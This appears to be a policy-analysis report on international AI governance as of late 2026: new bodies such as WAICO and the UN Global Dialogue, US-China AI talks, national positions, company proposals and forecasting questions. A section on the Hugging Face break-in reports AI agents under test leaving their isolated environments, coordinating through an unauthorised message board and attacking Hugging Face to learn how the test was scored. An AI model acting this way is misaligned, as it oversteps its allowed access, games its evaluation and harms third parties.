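Supporters of WAICO see it as a chance for countries that other AI forums have left out. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua. António Guterres, who attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. Guterres had earlier described the UN as the ideal home for an AI body, and people rarely criticise an organisation at its launch, so his praise may have been partly a courtesy.

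A week after the signing, some experts at a private discussion organised by Brookings saw WAICO as more of "an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, according to Tanner and colleagues, who do not name them. They noted that it had few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones. They also thought that China had done more to build up other countries' AI skills by releasing open models than by making diplomatic promises.

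Some of this criticism is too harsh. Ten of the first 29 members were African, and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo joined soon afterwards. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister to sign. The remark about open models may even point to a useful job for WAICO, because a free model is of little use to a country without the engineers to run it.

The complaint about commitments is stronger. WAICO's published aims don't require members to pay for anything, adopt a standard or admit an inspector, and members could meet all of these aims, at least on paper, by holding conferences.

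Five months is too short to settle the argument, because an impressive start may be only weak evidence that an organisation will be active later. Gray's study of economic organisations found that, of those that still existed, about 58 per cent were active and 42 per cent were "zombies". Suppose that 90 per cent of active organisations begin with an impressive ceremony, but so do 80 per cent of those that become zombies. Seeing such a ceremony should then raise our estimate that an organisation will be active only from 58 to 61 per cent.

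A funded work programme would be better evidence. If six in ten active organisations publish one in their first year and only two in ten future zombies do, seeing one should raise the estimate from 58 to about 80 per cent. The rates in both examples are invented, but they show that early evidence is useful only if a future zombie would be unlikely to produce it.

China's ratification is weak evidence that WAICO will carry out a work programme, since China proposed the organisation, will host it, and would probably have ratified either way. Ratification by Brazil or Indonesia would be stronger evidence, as would a budget to which several members contribute. The lack of achievements so far is also weak evidence that WAICO will fail to do so, because five months after the G7 created the FATF, it was a temporary group with a one-paragraph mandate.

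### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, in the same resolution that established the UN Scientific Panel. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the conference centre that will host the 2027 summit. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first AI forum to bring all 193 UN member states together with companies, researchers and campaigners. Its four main sessions covered AI's opportunities, unequal access, safety, and human rights and oversight.

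This membership is the Dialogue's main strength. The UN's advisers found in 2024 that 118 countries were party to none of seven leading AI initiatives, and the Dialogue includes all of them. Some experts at the Brookings discussion called the Geneva meeting the first real opportunity for governments of developing countries to influence global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

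The Dialogue's mandate limits what it can do. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that it meets for two days a year alongside other events and does not negotiate. The UN gave it no new money from the regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and the staff of existing organisations. If each of the 193 governments spoke for five minutes, the speeches alone would take about 16 hours, filling both working days.

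Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, wanted the Dialogue to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" over its first two sessions. The roadmap's six annexes would include a common framework for testing frontier models, rules for sharing computing power, and a paper on how to coordinate existing institutions. That paper would compare a council, a mechanism linking UN agencies, and an observatory.

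The plan covers more of a frontier AI body's tasks than anything else the UN has under way. But it depends on governments negotiating the annexes, and the Dialogue is a forum for exchanging views. Either the General Assembly would have to widen the Dialogue's mandate, or governments would have to negotiate elsewhere and bring the results to the Dialogue.

A good time to decide this will be May 2027, when the Dialogue's second session in New York coincides with a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for both the Dialogue and the panel. No third session is planned so far. The panel's members serve until February 2029, so they could soon be writing yearly reports with no Dialogue to present them to.

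### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced on 26 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks a few days earlier. The November dialogue is officially about "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to use the term.

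Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

For an incident channel to work, the two governments have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report, who receives warnings, what information a warning contains and what the recipient does with it. A week after Bessent's speech, they had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). We also don't know whether the break-in at Hugging Face would have been serious enough to report.

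The threshold is difficult to set. Suppose American officials are only 30 per cent sure that a stolen model is attacking foreign banks. If they always send a warning at that level of confidence, seven warnings in ten will be false alarms, and Chinese officials may learn to ignore them. If they wait until they are 90 per cent sure, nearly all their warnings will be right, but some will arrive too late to prevent the theft.

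Regular talks could make this easier. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to get used to talking before a crisis. Officials who have already discussed smaller incidents with each other can start on the problem itself, without first having to work out whether an alarming message from a stranger is a mistake or a trick.

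It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. As of 17 November, it was still to come, and Bessent had said that Trump and Xi would advance it when they met in Shenzhen at the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. That could mean a full meeting of experts or a brief exchange between the presidents.

The channel has only two participants and no organisation behind it, but it may be more relevant to frontier AI than WAICO, which has 38 members. The UN panel estimates that the two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. However, either president could drop the arrangement, and it gives the rest of the world nothing. If an American company's AI agents broke into hospitals in Kenya, the channel would not require anyone to tell the Kenyan government.

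### Pax Silica and the AI for Good Commission

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration, which had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. One of its projects comes close to verification. Tanner and colleagues describe a planned platform that would record where shipments come from and speed them through customs, beginning with a trial in Panama's ports.

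Belfield's proposed registry of advanced chips would need similar records. But the platform is meant to save honest traders time, and smugglers would not use it. Its funding is also modest for its ambition, with three planned agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Several experts at the Brookings discussion questioned what Pax Silica offered its members. After the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

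The AI for Good Global Commission is mainly concerned with access, and its priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the ITU, launched it on 2 July 2026 with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and government, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. It may be good at raising money and attention, but it would be a poor overseer of frontier AI because some of its members run the companies it would oversee.

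Participants in the Brookings discussion also worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would together encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps. Overlapping memberships give some reason for optimism. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, signed the WAICO agreement in July and is also represented on the AI for Good Commission. Togo belongs to WAICO and the commission. Smaller countries apparently don't feel they have to choose, although they may if belonging to one group starts to mean losing access to the other's technology.

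### What is left for a body from the summits

These new bodies remove part of the case for a summit institution. The two science panels already assess research, and WAICO, the commission and older development agencies all intend to spread AI's benefits. Another organisation for either purpose would mostly duplicate their work and add meetings.

Standards, however, could diverge. WAICO, which includes China but not the United States, plans to harmonise standards. The network of AI safety institutes, which includes the United States but not China, is already working out how to test models. If each group settled on its own method, the two could disagree about whether a model was dangerous without either making a mistake, as in the earlier example of the hacking test. Experts at the Brookings discussion thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. The risk of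 such a split makes a common forum more urgent than it was before WAICO.

Verification is still missing almost everywhere, and the new bodies probably make an inspectorate harder to create. China now has its own organisation, WAICO, to build up, and may see a separate agency from the summits as a competitor. The United States can point to its direct channel to Beijing when others ask for more. Small countries have few officials who understand AI, and those officials now have more meetings to attend. WAICO could also easily become the kind of weak agency that Cihon and colleagues feared would block a better one.

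Incident response is the most promising gap for a new institution to fill. The US-China channel connects the two most important countries, and the summits include both and most of the others. A small office attached to the summits could receive warnings from the channel, remove sensitive details and pass them on to governments that might be affected. It could also collect reports from countries that have no direct channel to Washington or Beijing. None of this needs a treaty, but the US and China would have to agree to share their warnings, and they have not said publicly when they would warn each other.

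## What governments and companies say, and what stands in the way

An office that passed on warnings about AI incidents, or almost any stronger institution, would need the agreement of the United States and China. Officials from both countries have told the UN their views fairly plainly. Many other countries discuss AI there too. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

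That figure mainly measures attention. A president who hopes AI will help farmers counts the same as one who wants inspectors in data centres. Votes and signatures are better evidence, because a government may have to accept the consequences.

### Why the United States refuses

Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told a UN Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025 that the United States opposed international control of the technology. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said, according to the UN's summary. He argued that heavy regulation encourages centralisation, slows innovation and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for tyranny. He also listed existential risk among the "ideological fixations" that he said endanger progress.

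In *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the Washington think tank CSIS found further reasons in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to CSIS, American officials believe that international bodies tend to favour burdensome rules and cultural agendas they dislike, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence in them. The officials would rather spread American standards by exporting American technology. A country that uses American models in its hospitals and ministries adopts many of those standards without signing an agreement.

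The US position was the same a year later. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that he saw no grounds for a pause or for new global structures. He said American representatives would make laws for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people. Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish state news agency, reported the speech in *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

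The argument about self-government deserves more respect than it usually gets, because Americans can vote out officials who write bad AI laws but can't vote out an agency in Geneva. But Australians can't vote out American officials either. If an American company's AI agent breaks into a computer in Canberra, Australian law may have little power over the people who built it. Kratsios's answer therefore works well for rules on a country's own use of AI, but badly for harm that crosses a border.

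The United States has not always taken this line. CSIS points out that during Trump's first term it endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI. Under President Biden it supported the Bletchley Declaration, a UN resolution and a Council of Europe treaty. But Trump's first administration vetoed the proposed International Panel on AI in 2019. A new president might therefore sign statements of principle again but still have little enthusiasm for a new body.

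### China's untested offer

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Council in 2025 that countries should reach a consensus on AI governance. He also criticised technological barriers, clearly meaning American export controls on chips. In 2026 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset for humanity, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also wanted more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

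CSIS sees self-interest in China's support for UN oversight. Rules that every country negotiates would dilute American influence, and China gains friends by defending the UN while the United States attacks it. A self-interested offer can still be useful, since the Soviet Union also had selfish reasons to help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The greater difficulty is that China can support UN oversight without giving anything up for as long as the United States is certain to block it. Nobody has yet asked Chinese leaders to choose between accepting an actual agency and keeping their own laboratories private.

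China's record is mixed. It already has binding rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content, so it has domestic regulators that an international body could work with. But none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by late 2025, and when China founded its own organisation, WAICO, it announced no verification role for it.

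Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position. Trump is isolated in what he says, but that matters less than in most negotiations because the other governments don't have the American models and can't build a system to oversee them without American help.

### Europe, Britain and India

France has done the most to bring frontier AI before the Security Council. On 31 December 2025, it joined Slovenia, Denmark and Greece in backing a joint statement on AI and peace, according to the Stimson Center. It then used its turn as Council president to call the September 2026 meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. French officials argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier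 to obtain.

But President Macron also told the General Assembly that France would compete to build frontier models, and that every region should have its own computing power and be able to audit the systems it uses. An international testing body could do the audits, or each region could hire its own auditors. A government that hopes to join the leaders in AI will also think carefully before agreeing to limits on them.

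The European Union has its AI Act, so it would probably have to change less than others to join a body that sets standards. According to CSIS, Western governments have generally supported the UN's Global Dialogue, partly for the sake of their reputations.

British ministers have been more interested in preparation. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Council in 2025 that "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives and that resilience was the only way forward. Resilience depends more on good hospitals and secure networks than on an international agency. Britain started the summits and coordinates the network of safety institutes, but it refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because it found the text too vague. It seems to prefer technical work with capable partners to declarations that every country can sign.

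India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters in New Delhi that he wanted as many countries as possible to back the summit declaration and hoped for more than 80, according to Common Dreams. In the end, 87 did. A host with that aim has a strong reason to remove any sentence that might stop a country from signing, so the number of signatures is little evidence of whether those countries would accept duties.

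### What developing countries ask for

Iraq spoke for the G77, the main group of developing countries, when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, and asked for meaningful steps to reduce gaps in AI infrastructure and skills. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council that week that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data.

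The same priority appeared in the consultations for the first Global Dialogue, in which governments ranked building capacity first while most other groups ranked safety first. Developing countries may still care about safety, since a ranking shows only the order of their priorities. If 60 out of 100 governments put capacity first and safety second, and the other 40 did the reverse, the group would rank capacity first even though every government had safety among its top two concerns.

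Several of these governments do want rules. In 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and companies could do with so much power. Panama's foreign minister asked for international regulation of the development and deployment of AI, and Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". All three were worried about who controls the technology. That is a different worry from people losing control of it altogether, but an agency might help with both.

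Barbados has made the best attempt to combine AI safety with building countries' technical capacity. On 23 November 2026, it and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with more than 250 delegates. Prime Minister Mia Mottley argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, Xinhua reported. On this view, a government needs engineers and computers before it can provide safety. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power and urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

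This could be the start of a bargain like the one behind the IAEA, in which countries accepted inspection in return for help with nuclear power. The summit's Call to Action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity, and the bargain depends on someone providing that money.

### What the companies asked for

Executives from three AI companies addressed the Security Council at the September 2026 meeting, along with Yoshua Bengio. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes their proposals.

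| Speaker | Standards and tests | Incidents | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Fast, accurate reporting and classification | Secure channels for sharing new threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Global tests for misuse and loss of control | Notification of incidents that affect global security | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways to verify promises |
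| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger standards for monitoring | Mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did | More open-source AI |
| Yoshua Bengio, UN Scientific Panel | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | A common definition and a shared reporting system | – |

Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

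All four wanted better reporting of incidents, even though they disagree about much else. Delangue thinks companies should not keep powerful systems closed, but OpenAI and Anthropic do so with their best models. Better reporting is a fairly safe request for a company to make, because a common system would oblige its competitors to disclose their failures too and would not stop anyone from training a model. Amodei's verification system would require more, since somebody would have to run it and companies would have to give them access.

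AI industry leaders disagree about slowing down. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to press on, according to *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune. The first group might benefit from rules that burden its rivals, and Huang could benefit from continued development because his company sells the chips.

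On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the three people who proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in 2023, suggested more specifically that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

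Shared limits address the reason companies weakened their promises to pause alone, because nobody falls behind if everyone stops at the same limit. But everyone has to measure that limit in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values for better predictions. To calculate it, a tester finds the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, takes the geometric mean of those probabilities and divides 1 by the result. If a model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

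Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. If the agreed limit were a perplexity of 3, a laboratory with a model at 3.1 could stop improving the model's predictions and use reinforcement learning to make it far better at breaking into computers, while staying within the limit.

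Kaplan's objections are serious, but they apply more to the choice of measure than to the idea of a shared limit. Whatever measure the companies choose, they will want someone other than a competitor to run the test. An international institution would suit this role, though a national safety institute could fill it for American companies. Shared limits are also meant to remove the fear of falling behind, and American laboratories would still have that fear if Chinese ones did not accept the limit.

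### Did the Hugging Face break-in change positions?

The incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents. The agents were supposed to work separately in closed environments. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

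Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The system that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company. The case is awkward for anyone who wants to keep the two countries' AI entirely apart or who thinks tighter restrictions on models always make people safer.

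On the day of the Council meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed another case, in which an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database in June.

These events changed what people talked about. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) links AI's prominence at the General Assembly to them and to warnings from people inside the companies. António Guterres, for example, focused on autonomous weapons, disinformation and unequal access at the Council in September 2025. A year later he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that isolated pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem.

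There is much less evidence that any government changed its mind about an institution after the break-in. People mostly fitted the incident into what they already believed. Kratsios "totally" rejected global governance before the break-in and rejected it again afterwards. China wanted a UN-centred system in both years. Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim, came away wanting more open-source AI, which the company had always promoted.

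The best candidate for a real change is the incident channel, which the United States and China agreed to set up when they met three days after the Council meeting. The timing is consistent with the break-in having prompted the agreement, but the two governments had also discussed AI in their trade talks, and Trump and Xi wanted something to announce. The break-in probably made incidents the obvious subject for an agreement that both presidents already wanted. Otherwise, the firmest response has been domestic. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, arguing that poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

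Supporters of an agency sometimes assume that a bad enough accident will persuade governments to back one. Nobody died in the Hugging Face accident and the company recovered, so it was not serious enough to test that assumption.

### Two rivals have most of the capability

An agency without the United States or China would leave out most of the computing power that matters, and neither country will accept limits that don't also apply to the other. Governments that try to go ahead without them have little to bargain with.

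The best reply to doubts about a deal is that few countries lead in AI, which makes an agreement simpler. Only the United States and China have to agree on the hard part, and other countries can join later, as they did after the superpowers settled the main terms of the nuclear treaty. The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance developing at three levels at once (like-minded coalitions, the US-China deal and the UN's universal forums) and suggests that these might eventually come together at the UN.

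Two governments can agree quickly, but they can also end the agreement quickly, and its terms may suit only them. Other countries would have more influence if they acted together as customers, because an administration that wants the world to buy American technology has to care at least a little about what its buyers want. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that at a meeting in June 2026, the American official Jacob Helberg urged partner countries not to try to build every part of the AI supply chain themselves.

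### Governments fear different things

American officials dismiss existential risk, Guterres warns of it, and African leaders worry about dependence. Russia's representative, citing the International Monetary Fund, told the Council in 2025 that AI could take over nearly 40 per cent of jobs. Each of the four would give an international agency a different purpose.

Amodei's narrow agreements are the most practical answer. Countries can agree that nobody should use AI to make biological weapons without agreeing on whether it could destroy humanity, and even a government that dismisses existential risk doesn't want foreign software in its health records.

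The drawback of this approach is that the easiest agreements change the least. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons, so a promise not to develop them with AI would add few new duties. The promise would become useful if it came with a common test of whether a model can help an amateur make such a weapon, and a rule about what a developer does when a model fails the test. But the agreement would then affect American companies directly, and Kratsios's objections would apply again.

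### Secrets and armies

Delangue's proposal shows how difficult the problem of secrecy is. Defenders need the full record of an AI agent's actions during an attack, but that record may also reveal an unfixed weakness in the victim's computers, the victim's private data and the developer's methods. Companies would hesitate to give it to an office where their competitors' governments had staff, and security services would hesitate even more.

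Most warnings don't need the full record. An office could report what kind of system the agent attacked, which weakness it used and how the victim stopped it, without naming the model or sharing the data. A government could act on that within hours. Investigators would need much more to learn why the agents attacked, but they could examine the records at the company without taking copies. Secrecy is therefore a much weaker objection to an office that sends warnings than to an agency that collects everything. Verifying limits on training is harder, for the technical reasons that apply to chips and model weights.

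Military use is even more difficult. The UN left it out of both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which CSIS takes as a sign that states prefer to discuss it in separate security forums. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Council on 24 November 2026 that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring and that AI was shaping more decisions in war, from gathering intelligence to choosing targets.

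Supporters can reply that the IAEA began with civilian material and did not cover the great powers' weapons. Private companies build most frontier models, so an agency that covered only commercial models would still cover many of them. But the military exemption might grow. If an American or Chinese company could avoid a test by moving a training run into a defence contract, companies with the most dangerous projects would have the most reason to do so. An agreement could reduce this risk by covering every training run above a certain size and exempting only military use of the finished model. Neither government has shown any interest in such a rule.

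### Treaties are slow, and the technology is fast

The Stimson Center says the UN is using procedures from the age of telegrams to deal with technology that changes faster than diplomats can agree. Guterres, for example, wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed only to start developing rules. They gave experts two years to write them and did not decide whether the rules would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

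Founders can avoid much of the problem by starting without a treaty. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in five months without one. If governments want a treaty, they can put the purpose and voting rules in it and let a permanent staff revise the technical standards.

Even if negotiations took only a year, AI systems would by the end be able to complete tasks three to eight times longer than at the start, at the pace of progress the UN panel cites. Negotiators therefore have good reason to decide early who may change the rules, and to spend less time on the first version.

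### A few members or all of them

A small group can agree sooner but has less legitimacy. China's representatives have called such a group a club of wealthy nations, and many developing countries agree. In a universal body, each of the 193 members may want something in return for its consent.

Two tracks with different members, as Velasco and colleagues proposed for the summits, are probably the best compromise. Their weakness is that the wider group has little reason to follow rules that the smaller one wrote. The Bridgetown proposals suggest how to give it a reason. Countries that adopt the standards could get access to a shared pool of chips and help with testing models in their own languages. This would cost far less than the leading companies spend on computing, but more than any government has offered so far. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has promised a global AI hub to bring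 international organisations and development banks together, so at least one rich country may be willing to contribute.

### Guterres's deadline and the missing successor

In Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He had also asked for a framework in September, but without a deadline.

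A framework is a smaller commitment than an agency, and governments could adopt one as a voluntary text. The word "oversight" could mean anything from a yearly report to a team of inspectors. His deadline falls in November 2027, after the UN dialogue in New York in May and the Geneva summit in June, so governments could work on the framework at both. AFP called international regulation little more than a pipe dream while the two leading countries compete, which seems fair for binding regulation. But a voluntary framework by the end of 2027 is quite possible, since governments have already signed several similar texts.

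Guterres will not be there to press for it, because his term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. After the tenth informal poll on 30 November, nobody had both. AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these results, which are leaks from a secret ballot:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those who discourage |
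|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Some diplomats think an under-secretary-general may have to act as caretaker in January. A caretaker could keep the panel and the dialogue running but would find it hard to launch anything new.

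Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, call the timing critical for AI governance. They want the next Secretary-General to build on the panel's report and on the projects that Guterres announced in July, which include a Global Fund for AI and a network to build countries' skills. The choice of person matters somewhat, because a Secretary-General can keep a subject on the agenda, bring governments together and find donors, and officials of existing organisations have helped to create many new ones. But only member states can found an agency. A candidate who campaigned for strong control of AI would also need the votes of the two countries it would affect most, so the selection process favours people who have said little that either could object to.

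Two of the four candidates for Secretary-General are connected to the subject. Grossi runs the agency that people often compare an AI body with, and Nusseibeh's country, the UAE, will co-chair the Geneva summit. It would be a mistake to read much into either connection. Grossi's experience might make him more cautious about promising what inspectors can do, and Nusseibeh would have to serve 192 other member states as well as her own.

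### How well speeches predict signatures

The American record is the best test, because American officials have spoken so clearly and have then had several things to accept or refuse.

| Date | What American officials said | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | – | Let the General Assembly create the UN panel and dialogue by consensus |
| September 2025 | "Totally" rejected control by international bodies | Stayed away from the dialogue's launch the next day |
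| February 2026, at the UN | Called the panel an overreach | Voted against appointing its members |
| February 2026, in New Delhi | "Totally" rejected global governance | Endorsed the summit declaration |
| September 2026 | Rejected a "globalist scheme" | Agreed to an incident channel with China |

The New Delhi case is the most instructive because the United States endorsed the declaration there despite rejecting global AI governance. Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios repeated the American position in New Delhi on 20 February, shortly before the declaration came out. Common Dreams concluded that the United States would apparently not endorse the text. "Global governance" is a loose term, and the administration evidently didn't think that a voluntary declaration counted.

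No simple rule fits all of these cases, few as they are. A better rule might be that the United States accepts whatever gives nobody authority over American companies. This fits New Delhi and the incident channel, but not the UN panel, which has no authority over anyone, or the voluntary Paris statement, which the United States refused to sign. Dislike of the UN explains the vote on the panel, but not the consensus of August 2025.

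The refusals are good evidence that this administration will not join a UN agency with power over American laboratories, since it has rejected that idea in every forum and reversing itself would hurt it politically at home. But it may not object to a small office for incident reports outside the UN, which resembles things the United States has already accepted, and the refusals are poor evidence that it would.

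Statements of support are less reliable than refusals, because a government that would never admit foreign testers can still praise international cooperation. Most of the 128 speakers risked nothing by mentioning AI. Stronger evidence would be a government offering money for a secretariat, lending it staff for several years, or letting another country's experts test a model before release. For the United States and China, the first such sign could be a warning sent through their new channel and also shared with a third country.

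## What forecasters expect

Forecasting websites give probabilities of 35 to 66 per cent that different international AI bodies will be created before 2030. The range is wide partly because few people are forecasting and partly because the questions differ in what they count as an institution.

### How a forecast gets a score

On Metaculus, people estimate the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, and they can revise their estimates until the question closes. The site combines the estimates into a "community prediction". On Manifold, people bet play money. A "yes" share pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.64 corresponds to a probability of 64 per cent.

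Once the outcome is clear, anyone can score the forecast. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 35 per cent scores (1 − 0.35)² = 0.42 if the event happens and 0.35² = 0.12 if it doesn't. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes the probability is 35 per cent can expect a score of about 0.23 by saying so, but 0.35 by calling the event impossible.

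All this depends on people agreeing about whether the event happened, so the resolution criteria need to be precise. Those for Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit make ...* were loose, requiring "concrete and meaningful commitments to advance AI safety" at Bletchley Park. Forty-three people gave forecasts, and the question resolved as no. That is defensible, since the Bletchley Declaration contained no measurable duties, but another judge could have pointed to the smaller group's statement on testing models and said yes. Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?* also depends on interpretation, in this case of what "active" means for a body whose secretariat is now at the OECD. It resolved as yes for 2026.

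Some forecasting questions have no fair answer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has annulled about 8 per cent of its questions.

Tight criteria can also exclude an event that seems to be exactly what the question was about. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey on when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

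### The main questions

| Question | Deadline | Probability | Forecasters or traders | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI safety organisation with at least three G7 countries (Metaculus) | End of 2028 | 49% | 90 | 2026 |
| IAEA-like regulator for transformative AI (Metaculus) | End of 2029 | 47% | 87 | 2026 |
| IAEA-like watchdog in legal force (Manifold) | 30 May 2027 | 64% | 20 | December 2025 |
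| United States and China party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development (Metaculus) | Before 2030 | 12% | 31 | 2026 |

The closest match to a summit institution is Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be ...*, which requires "participation from at least three G7 countries". Forecasters put the probability at about 46 per cent in September 2025 and 35 per cent in July 2026, when 86 people had taken part. It was 49 per cent when Metaculus counted 90 forecasters. The probability changes enough that people have also forecast its movements. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) allowed bots, and its 84 forecasters gave a 43 per cent chance of yes. It resolved as no.

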